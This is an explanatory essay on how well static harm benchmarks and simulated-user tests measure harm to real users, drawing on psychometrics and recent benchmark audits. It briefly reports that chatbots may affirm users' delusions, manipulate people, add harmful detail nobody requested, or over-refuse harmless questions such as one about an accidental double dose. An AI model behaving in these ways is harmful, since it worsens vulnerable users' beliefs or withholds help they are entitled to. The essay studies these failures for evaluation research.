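# Simulated users and static harm benchmarks as evidence of AI harm: how valid are they?

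## Construct validity and the two substitutes for measuring harm

Static harm benchmarks and simulated users are two substitutes for observing whether an AI system harms the people who use it. In a static harm benchmark, an evaluator sends the system a fixed set of prompts and scores each reply for harmfulness. In a simulated-user test, a second language model plays a person and talks with the system. Developers run both kinds of test before they release a model. How well the scores support conclusions about harm to people is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for tests of traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly.

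Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that AI-induced psychosis was rare, and that earlier evidence on whether chatbots deepen users' delusions consisted of single case reports and simulated exchanges. Of the cases the clinicians found, 61% were people in a first episode of psychosis, according to Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026).

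A developer cannot do this before release, because there are no patients yet. It also cannot run the obvious experiment, because researchers may not set out to cause real harm to their participants. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) accepted this limit for their own studies at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rare harms are also hard to detect. Suppose that one user in 10,000 developed a delusion in a year of ordinary chatbot use and that a new model doubled the rate. A randomised trial with conventional settings (5% significance, 80% power) would need about 235,000 people in each arm to detect the doubling.

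So developers test the model's replies. In October 2025 OpenAI added a mental-health set to the evaluations it runs before a release. According to its GPT-5.1 release, the set covers conversations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Language models grade the replies, and the main metric, "not_unsafe", records whether the output stayed within the company's policy. By May 2026 OpenAI was using both substitutes on a single model. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has one section on challenging prompts for disallowed content and another on mental-health benchmarks with "adversarial user simulations".

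### How each substitute produces a score

A static harm benchmark has two separable parts, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, call the prompt set and the scorer. The benchmark's designers choose categories of harm, often from the usage policies of AI providers, and write or collect prompts for each. The target model, meaning the system under test, replies to every prompt. The scorer then turns each reply into a verdict. It comprises a judge (usually another language model, an "LLM judge"), the judge's instructions, a scale and a threshold. Finally the evaluator averages. If s(rᵢ) is the judge's score for the reply to prompt i, and τ is the threshold, the unsafe rate over N prompts is

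U = (1/N) × (number of prompts for which s(rᵢ) ≥ τ).

The same four replies, scored 2, 3, 4 and 5, have an unsafe rate of 50% if scores of 4 or higher count as unsafe, and 75% if the threshold is 3.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from provider policies but each set a different threshold for an unsafe reply. HarmEval's judge flags a reply that raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1 that combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was. HEx-PHI uses a five-point scale for how far a reply complies in violation of policy. ForbiddenQuestions requires only some level of answer. None of the five measures what a reader does with the reply.

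In a simulated-user test, a second model plays a person described in a persona prompt, such as a student who has slept badly for a week and suspects that strangers on the train are sending signals. The simulated user writes an opening message, and then the target model and the simulated user reply to each other for a set number of turns. Because the target's replies shape the simulated user's later messages, a belief can build up gradually, which cannot happen with a fixed list of prompts.

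Evaluators finish the test in one of two ways. They may give the whole conversation to an LLM judge with a rubric, much as in a static benchmark. Or they may question the simulated user before and after the conversation, for example about how certain it is, from 0 to 100, that the strangers are sending signals, and treat the difference as the effect on a person. The second method depends much more on the simulation being realistic, because the language model produces the measured harm as well as the user's messages. Either way, evaluators average over personas, so the result depends on which personas they wrote. An adversarial simulation, in which the simulated user has instructions to push the target towards a failure, can uncover bad replies that ordinary testing would miss, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would get them.

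### What makes a score valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that an investigator assumes exists and shows in test performance. Construct validity becomes an issue, they wrote, when "no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate" to define what is being measured. In their example, scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition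 an unlikely explanation.

On this account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and eventually to things people can observe. Validation requires some agreement about the network. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies the second will not satisfy the first. Similarly, a researcher who defines harm as a policy violation and one who defines it as a worsened illness may reasonably disagree about whether the same benchmark score measures harm.

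Later theorists shifted the emphasis from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychometrician Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions that follow from them, so studying validity includes studying the consequences of using a test. He named two general threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow, as when a benchmark for delusions contains only single messages and leaves out slow escalation. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the construct affects the score, as when an LLM judge rates a reply as safer because its tone is polite. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out a procedure for validation, in which researchers write out every inference between the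 responses and the final claim and then evaluate each one. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane adds that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it, so a benchmark that does measure policy violations may still be a poor basis for deciding to release a model.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree, arguing in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and correlations are at most evidence for it. A benchmark with no users therefore cannot be valid for measuring harm to users, because no such harm can cause its scores. A disposition of the model could cause them, such as a tendency to endorse false beliefs, but whether that disposition injures anyone is a separate causal question. This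 approach is useful because it makes evaluators name the attribute they are measuring. But regulators and developers usually have a score already and want to know what they can conclude from it, so Messick and Kane's approach is more practical for them.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, brought that approach to AI evaluation. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot, and argue that the evidence required grows with the distance between the measurement and the claim. "The judge marked 3% of these replies unsafe" needs little beyond the data. "This model seldom endorses delusions" needs evidence that the prompts cover the ways delusions come up and that the judge recognises endorsement. "This model does not make its users' delusions worse" needs evidence about users. The same 3% may support the first claim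 but provide very little support for the third, so the measurement can still be useful when a broad claim based on it fails.

### From a concept to a number

Disputes about benchmarks can concern what harm is or whether the test detects it. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a four-level framework adapted from political science. The background concept is the broad set of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. The measurement instrument is the set of procedures that apply the definition, and the measurements are the resulting numbers.

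For the chatbot question, the background concept might be "making delusions worse". One systematized concept would be the number of times per conversation that the model affirms a false belief as true or gives new support for it. The instrument would be the judge, its rubric and a rule for adding up the counts, and a measurement might be 0.4 affirmations per conversation. A psychiatrist who knows nothing about LLM judges could still object to the definition, perhaps because failing to suggest help also matters. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Choices about what the concept means are then made in rubrics and code, where few outsiders can contest them. The four levels don't cover the choice of which conversations to measure, although that choice determines the population the number applies to.

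Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, is one kind of evidence that a benchmark score means what its users take it to mean. For example, a benchmark and a panel of psychiatrists should rank models similarly by how readily they endorse delusions. Wallach and colleagues want the comparison measure to be validated already, which is difficult where nobody agrees on the correct labels. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the measures share parts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT, so a quirk of that model could push all three scores in the same direction.

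Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different things do not correlate too strongly. For example, Wallach and colleagues say that a measure of text that demeans social groups should not simply track negative sentiment, though some correlation is expected because demeaning text is often negative. Khan and Hadfield-Menell test convergent and discriminant validity together by checking whether fraud scores from different benchmarks agree more closely than fraud scores agree with scores for other harms within one benchmark.

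A test has predictive validity if its scores predict the outcome of interest. For delusions, this would mean that users of models with worse scores later showed more, or firmer, delusional beliefs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines ecological validity as a test's relevance to real-world settings. A prompt that states a delusion in one sentence has little ecological validity if real delusions emerge over weeks, in between requests for help with coursework.

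### The chain from a bad reply to a harmed person

Kane advises writing out the inferences. Going from a benchmark score to harm requires four: that the reply is bad, that real users would encounter it, that they would believe it or act on it, and that they would be worse off as a result. The expected harm from n conversations is roughly n × m × a × w, where m is the share of real conversations that contain the bad reply, a is the share of those in which the user believes or acts on it, and w is the share of those in which the user ends up worse off.

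A benchmark's unsafe rate is not the same as m, and the difference can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are of a rare kind that occurs in one real conversation in 10,000, and the other half are of a common kind that occurs in one in 100. Model A fails on 20% of the rare prompts and none of the common ones, so its unsafe rate is 10%. Model B fails on 4% of the common prompts and none of the rare ones, so its unsafe rate is 2%. Over a million real conversations, A would produce 20 bad replies and B would produce 400.

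The later terms raise a further problem because they are not independent of m. People who raise a suspicion about strangers on a train are more likely than the average user both to receive an affirming reply and to believe it. The high share of first-episode patients in the Vanderbilt records would be consistent with this pattern but does not establish it. An evaluator who estimates a on the general population and then multiplies the terms may get a figure that is far too low.

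A static benchmark provides evidence on the first link, and on the second only if its designers sampled the prompts from real use in known proportions. A simulated-user test can also provide evidence on the third link, because the simulated user responds to the reply, but that evidence is only as good as the resemblance between the simulated response and a person's. Akbulut and colleagues raise this objection about manipulation, which they regard as involving two parties, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. Neither substitute can observe the last link, because neither involves a person who could end up worse off.

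How much of the chain an evaluator needs depends on the kind of harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, a wrong in how the AI treats a person, from outcome harm, a bad result for that person. Manipulation as they define it bypasses or undermines someone's capacity to reason, so it is a process harm even when it fails, and it becomes an outcome harm if it changes what the person believes or does to their detriment. A claim about process harm needs only the first two links, and the substitutes are strongest here because the evidence is in the model's own words. Akbulut and colleagues also argue for counting process harms before release because the model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe at that stage, and it might predict outcomes. But in their experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people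 changed their minds. Legal definitions can also require the whole chain. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Simulated users can resemble people in three ways. Surface realism is how much their messages or answers look like a person's, including the typing errors and changes of subject. Level fidelity is whether they do something as often as real people do. Effect fidelity is whether they change as much as real people do when the AI's behaviour changes. Suppose that 10% of real users adopt a false belief after talking with a neutral model and 20% after talking with a flattering one. A simulation that gives 40% and 50% has poor level fidelity but correctly shows that flattery adds ten percentage points. Another that gives 15% for both models matches the real average but misses the effect. Surface realism would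 not reveal either error, because both simulations could produce convincing messages. A developer choosing between the two models could rely only on the first simulation, but its estimate of how many people adopt the belief would be three times too high on average.

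## What a safe or unsafe label records and what it leaves out

An unsafe rate is the share of replies labelled unsafe rather than safe, but these labels can mean different things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates instruction compliance (whether the model did what a harmful prompt asked) from harmful consequence (whether its output could hurt somebody). In the paper's example, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as a success. A person who asks whether the headline could mislead anyone would probably call it harmless.

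Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output. Five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a published unsafe rate counts responses that comply with a request or responses that are dangerous.

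### Likelihood and severity

A model can score better on a benchmark and still do more harm, even if the judge labels every reply correctly. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts and one person reads each reply. The judge flags 100 of model A's replies as unsafe and 50 of model B's. A's unsafe replies are crude, and each has a 1% chance of harming its reader. B's are more convincing, and each has a 10% chance. The expected number of people harmed by these replies is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for A and 50 × 0.10 = 5 for B.

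With severity included, and with the risk allowed to differ between users, the expected harm per conversation is a sum over every combination of prompt x, reply r and user u:

H = Σ P(x, u) × P(r | x) × h(r, u) × s(r, u).

P(x, u) is the chance that a conversation has user u sending prompt x, and P(r | x) is the chance that the model gives reply r to that prompt. h is the chance that the reply leads to harm when this user reads it, and s is the severity of that harm. Evaluators who report an unsafe rate usually sample one reply per prompt and replace h × s with 1 or 0. Even with realistic prompt weights, ranking models by this rate would be correct only if their flagged replies were about equally dangerous on average, and in the example those averages differ by a factor of ten.

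Sampling one reply per prompt hides rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a "safe" model's harmful replies to a given prompt are often rare but would still occur at the scale of deployment. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, a benchmark that samples it once will almost certainly record "safe", but a million users who sent the same prompt would receive about 100 dangerous replies. The paper's method for estimating such small probabilities involves building a deliberately unsafe model, and it still relies on an LLM judge to recognise the bad outputs.

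A safe or unsafe label does not record how severe a harmful reply is. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, by Hu, Wei and Atluri at Microsoft (2026), trained annotators graded 1,250 replies from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm on a scale from 0 to 3. They graded 141 replies (11.3%) above zero, of which 95 were low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high. If every reply above zero is labelled unsafe, the unsafe rate would be the same even if all 141 were high in severity. Because annotators wrote the prompts to cover the categories and severity levels, the figures do not estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

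The annotators also graded the prompts, so Hu and colleagues could compare the severity of each reply with that of the prompt just before it. In 40 cases the reply was more severe, and in 32 of those the prompt was entirely safe. Some of these replies added harmful detail that nobody had requested. When only the reply is labeled, such a reply gets the same label as a mildly harmful answer to a much more harmful request, where the model has at least reduced the danger.

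Evaluators can keep more of this information by using several scales. *SafeRBench* (2025), for instance, instructs its judge to give one score from 0 to 3 for ethical, legal and social risk and another for how feasible the content would be to carry out. Separate scores help with instructions that sound alarming but would not work. The feasibility score does not give h, because feasibility in general is different from the chance that a particular reader will try.

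### Disagreement among raters

A single label also doesn't show how many people would have chosen the other one. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed this disagreement by asking 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They kept the 104 raters whose work was careful enough, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and one "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

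In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe for 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. Using the expert labels instead of the crowd's would therefore raise the unsafe rate by about 26 percentage points.

When only a few people rate a conversation, its label also depends partly on who happened to be recruited. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless rating or a badly designed task, so some of the disagreement they found may not reflect different values.

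*DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, found that agreement between raters depended on the kind of harm. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, averaged 0.31 for the harmful-or-safe label. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). Raters disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-reply pairs, and a fifth person then judged 57 of these harmful. The harm rate was 17.5% among the undisputed pairs and 23.6% among all pairs after those decisions. It would have been 40% if every disputed pair had been counted as harmful, and 13% if none had.

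Part of this disagreement may come from the binary label. When the *DisaBench* annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale, they put the categories in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. People who agree about which of two prompts is worse can still disagree about whether each is safe if they set different thresholds for harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for graded ratings of harm. Its raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, a difference that a safe-or-unsafe label would ignore. These results suggest that people can rate harm consistently, though the two coefficients come from different tasks and are not directly comparable.

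Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, tested how much information a yes-or-no label loses. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared the average ratings with the output of WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's yes-or-no label missed the human average by 0.40, about the same as random guessing (0.39). The probability that WildGuard assigned to "unsafe" before rounding missed by 0.36, and GPT-4.1, which gave a score directly, missed by 0.26. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, which are the worst case for a yes-or-no label, and had people rate prompts instead of replies. A yes-or-no label would lose much less information on benchmarks full of blatant requests.

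In the same data, public raters gave higher ratings to prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers such as self-harm. They tended to give lower ratings to prompts involving psychological and social harms, which they may undervalue. If raters treat replies similarly, a benchmark that uses their labels could give too little weight to emotional dependence or a worsening delusion. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance in ratings, and traits of the raters about 2%.

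### Who is reading

Raters might all agree that a reply is safe for most people and still overlook someone it would hurt. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much safety scores change when the evaluator knows who is asking.

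The researchers chose four themes each from health and personal finance advice. The health themes were diet, mental health, substance use and family caregiving, and the financial themes were small investments, saving, debt and major purchases such as a home. The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to filter them and turn them into general questions with no personal details, and kept six questions per theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered these questions.

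Kempermann and colleagues recruited people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising and asked them to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client had several risks that made each other worse. The researchers then chose three profiles per level for each theme.

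Both "raters" were the same language model, OpenAI's o3, with different instructions. One saw only the question and the reply and judged safety for a generic user. The other also saw the profile. Each scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the reply's safeguards, then combined these into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ranges below cover the three models' mean scores.

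| Domain | No user context | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the ratings of the same replies fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One such profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends a calorie deficit and weighing oneself once or twice a week, which Kempermann and colleagues regard as possible triggers for a relapse. The reply mentions a history of disordered eating only at the end, in a general note about seeing a professional.

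Real users might prevent the problem by saying more about themselves. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They ranked the facts either by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely regular chatbot users (100 per theme) said they were to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, largely because the two lists overlapped. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

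Disclosing the five most relevant facts in the prompt narrowed the gap for highly vulnerable users but didn't close it. In finance, the gap fell from between 1.7 and 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. In health, it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Disclosure removed about half or more of the gap in finance, although Kempermann and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. The gaps they report are larger than the differences between the mean scores, which suggests that they averaged absolute differences. If so, random variation in the judge's scores would leave some gap whatever users disclosed.

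A more important source of uncertainty about the size of the original gap is the instructions given to the judge that saw the profile. They allowed it to score one point lower than the general rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. The instructions alone could therefore account for up to one of the two points lost by the vulnerable group, and up to two of the 2.3 to 2.6 points between the low- and high-vulnerability groups.

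Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that no experts checked the judge's scores, and one of their own examples shows why such a check matters. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit-card debt and no savings asks whether to invest or save a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the reply for suggesting a savings account, since the interest on the debt would be far higher. But the reply suggests the account only while the user decides, and its next step is to pay off high-interest debt, including credit cards. A financial adviser might well consider that advice adequate.

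Only the replies in this study came directly from the systems being tested. Language models wrote the questions and disclosures, professionals invented the clients, and chatbot users ranked what they would share without sharing it. The study gives good reason to think that a score can hide large differences in risk when it ignores who is reading the reply, because the anorexia example is convincing even without a judge. The study cannot show how many real users are in that position or how many would follow the advice.

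Giving an LLM judge more context is also a less reliable remedy than it appears. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges. Explaining unfamiliar new slang raised their F1 score, which reflects both missed unsafe cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. But when the definition of safety changed, the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. A user profile supplies new facts that judges can use, but applying it can also mean labeling ordinary advice unsafe, which they may fail to do. The o3 judge clearly responded to the profiles, but another judge might hardly change its verdicts, and an evaluator could mistake that for evidence that the advice suits everyone.

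### Harms that build up over an interaction

The harms discussed so far could follow from a single reply. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that some harms cannot be found by judging one reply. Their examples include manipulation, unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and overreliance, such as when someone delays professional help because an empathetic model seems to be enough.

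Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways in which single replies can mislead an evaluator. First, a harmful pattern may be compositional, meaning that each reply is benign and only the repetition does damage. Suppose every reply makes a user half a point more certain, on a scale from 0 to 100, that strangers on the train are sending signals. A judge would have little reason to flag any one reply, but after 60 the user's certainty has risen by 30 points. Second, the behaviour may be emergent, appearing only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models' expressions of selfhood, emotion and relationship appear disproportionately later in a conversation, where a test with one prompt and one reply would not find them.

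These two points support scoring whole conversations, which does not require human participants. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves count simulated-user tests as interactive when the simulated user adapts realistically.

They also argue that interaction harms lie in the effect on the user, so even a complete transcript would not show whether harm occurred. An evaluator can correctly classify a message as friendly without learning whether it made anyone dependent, even in a conversation with only one reply. They therefore propose measuring beliefs, decisions, emotional states and dependence in people. Akbulut and colleagues raise a similar objection about manipulation, but this argument covers interaction harms in general.

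The argument is convincing for outcome harms, although it is largely conceptual and does not establish how common those harms are. It is weaker for process harms, because a transcript can show them. Ibrahim and colleagues do not want to abandon static tests. Once experiments on people have shown that a behaviour leads to a particular effect, evaluators can look for that behaviour with an inexpensive fixed test.

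### When the reply is close to the harm

For some content, an "unsafe" label comes close to recording the harm itself. Sexual material about children is wrong even if no reader believes it or acts on it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static methods work for toxic or illegal output, since an evaluator only has to classify the content against established criteria. Who reads such content and what they do next can affect how much further damage follows, but not whether the model should have produced it.

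Weapons instructions are a slightly different case, because somebody still has to use them before they cause harm. The severity s may be so great that even a tiny chance of use matters, and people who ask for these instructions are more likely than others to want to use them. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies themselves, they varied the standard accordingly. For weapons or hacking, they counted a reply as harmful if it complied by giving steps, even ones that would not work. For fake news, they required a plausible harmful consequence. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that an unsafe rate for weapons prompts measures the model's willingness to help more than the danger of what it provides. Judging that danger takes expertise. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can check computer code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

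Fixed items are also cheap to run, and a developer can send the same 1,000 prompts to every version of a model. If the unsafe rate rises from 2% to 6% with the same scorer, the difference is more than four times its standard error, so the model's behaviour on those prompts has almost certainly changed. The developer can investigate without knowing how many people each unsafe reply would hurt. With simulated or real users, the prompts would vary between versions, and the cause of a change would be harder to identify. This argument supports comparisons over time within one benchmark and with the same scorer, since changing the scorer can change the result on its own.

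### Refusals that count as safe

A model that refused every prompt would have an unsafe rate of zero. Over-refusal tests are meant to detect this. XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, includes safe questions that a cautious model might wrongly decline. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, for instance, uses a violent word but is harmless. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) separates risk in a request's wording from risk in its outcome, and its score penalises models both for complying with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones.

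Refusals also differ in quality. Annotators for Hu and colleagues scored each reply's relevance, giving the lowest mark to unrelated answers and to generic refusals that did not acknowledge what the person wanted. Of the 1,109 replies with no harmful content, 2.5% received that mark. Better refusals included an explanation and a safe alternative. Both kinds of refusal receive the same label, although they may affect someone who mentions self-harm quite differently.

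A refusal has its own h and s in the sum. Someone who has accidentally taken a double dose of a medicine and asks whether it is dangerous could come to harm because the model declines to discuss overdoses. A binary label counts that reply as zero. If a developer then trains the next model to lower its unsafe rate, more refusals of this kind will improve its score, while the expected harm to such users may rise.

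## Statistical audits of static harm benchmarks

Some faults in static harm benchmarks appear only when researchers run many models on many benchmarks, unlike an unhelpful refusal scored as safe, which anyone can spot by reading a single reply. Two benchmarks that both measure willingness to help with fraud should rank the same models in roughly the same order, and replacing one reasonable judge with another should not change which model looks safest. Researchers can check both without recruiting participants, and several groups did so in 2026.

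### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522 of these, and 29 experts read the rest and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One main reviewer per paper answered a fixed set of questions about the concept behind the benchmark, its tasks, its scoring and the evidence for its claims.

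Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the concept they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.

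Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If model A gives unsafe replies to 6% of 200 prompts and model B to 9%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points (treating the replies as independent). The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a leaderboard without error bars would still list A as safer.

These percentages are approximate, because agreement between the two reviewers who coded 46 of the papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, 68% used single exchanges, and only 36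 distinguished levels of severity.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the choice of prompts and scorer changes benchmark results, which counting weaknesses in papers does not reveal. They gave the prompt sets of the five benchmarks they studied to 13 open models and had all five scorers judge the replies, making 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" (altered to stop them refusing), and six were versions that other developers had fine-tuned, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer judged that same answer, so differences between scorers cannot come from chance variation in the replies.

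The ForbiddenQuestions prompts gave the most extreme result, with their own scorer labelling 97% of the replies unsafe. For the same replies, the figure was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The thresholds explain the gap, since the ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags almost any answer, while JailbreakBench's flags only specific harmful details. The researchers excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer when they compared rankings because a scorer that flags nearly everything cannot distinguish between models.

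Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared how much each model's unsafe rate varied when only the scorer changed and when only the prompts changed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. Changing the scorer produced more variation for 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05. They call this "suggestive rather than conclusive". Because they compared whole scorers, their design also can't separate the effects of the judge model, the rubric and the threshold.

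Across prompt sets, the unsafe rate varied least with JailbreakBench's scorer (a standard deviation of 0.056) and most with StrongREJECT's (0.142). The researchers attribute the steadier results to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. Part of the reason may also be that a strict scorer gives low rates everywhere, and low rates have less room to vary. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval, whose designers had selected prompts for toxic wording and whose prompts often drew borderline replies. For instance, when a prompt asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, one scorer may penalise any substantial explanation while another checks for steps that someone could follow.

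Safety scores also depend on the format of the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same items as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 percentage points on a bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The multiple-choice answers were scored with an answer key and the open-ended ones by an LLM judge, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scorer. The open-ended version is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people rarely supply a list of possible replies.

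Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks would distinguish six models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as evidence that results barely generalise from one benchmark to another. The interval in the October 2026 version of Gringras's paper is too wide to support such a strong conclusion, since the combined score could be useless or very reliable. The result does support Gringras's advice against basing a release decision on a single combined score.

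### Agreement within a category of harm

Differences in unsafe rates would matter less if the benchmarks still ranked models in the same order. To check this for each kind of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the multitrait-multimethod approach, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It measures several traits with several methods. If a questionnaire and an interview both measure anxiety and ambition, the two anxiety scores should correlate more strongly with each other than the questionnaire's anxiety score does with its ambition score. If they don't, people's scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

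Here the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. For fraud, for example, each benchmark ranks the 13 models on its fraud prompts alone, and the convergent correlation is the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks. The discriminant correlation is the average correlation between the fraud ranking and the rankings for other harms within the same benchmark. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

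| Harm category | Convergent (same harm, different benchmarks) | Discriminant (different harms, same benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
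| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

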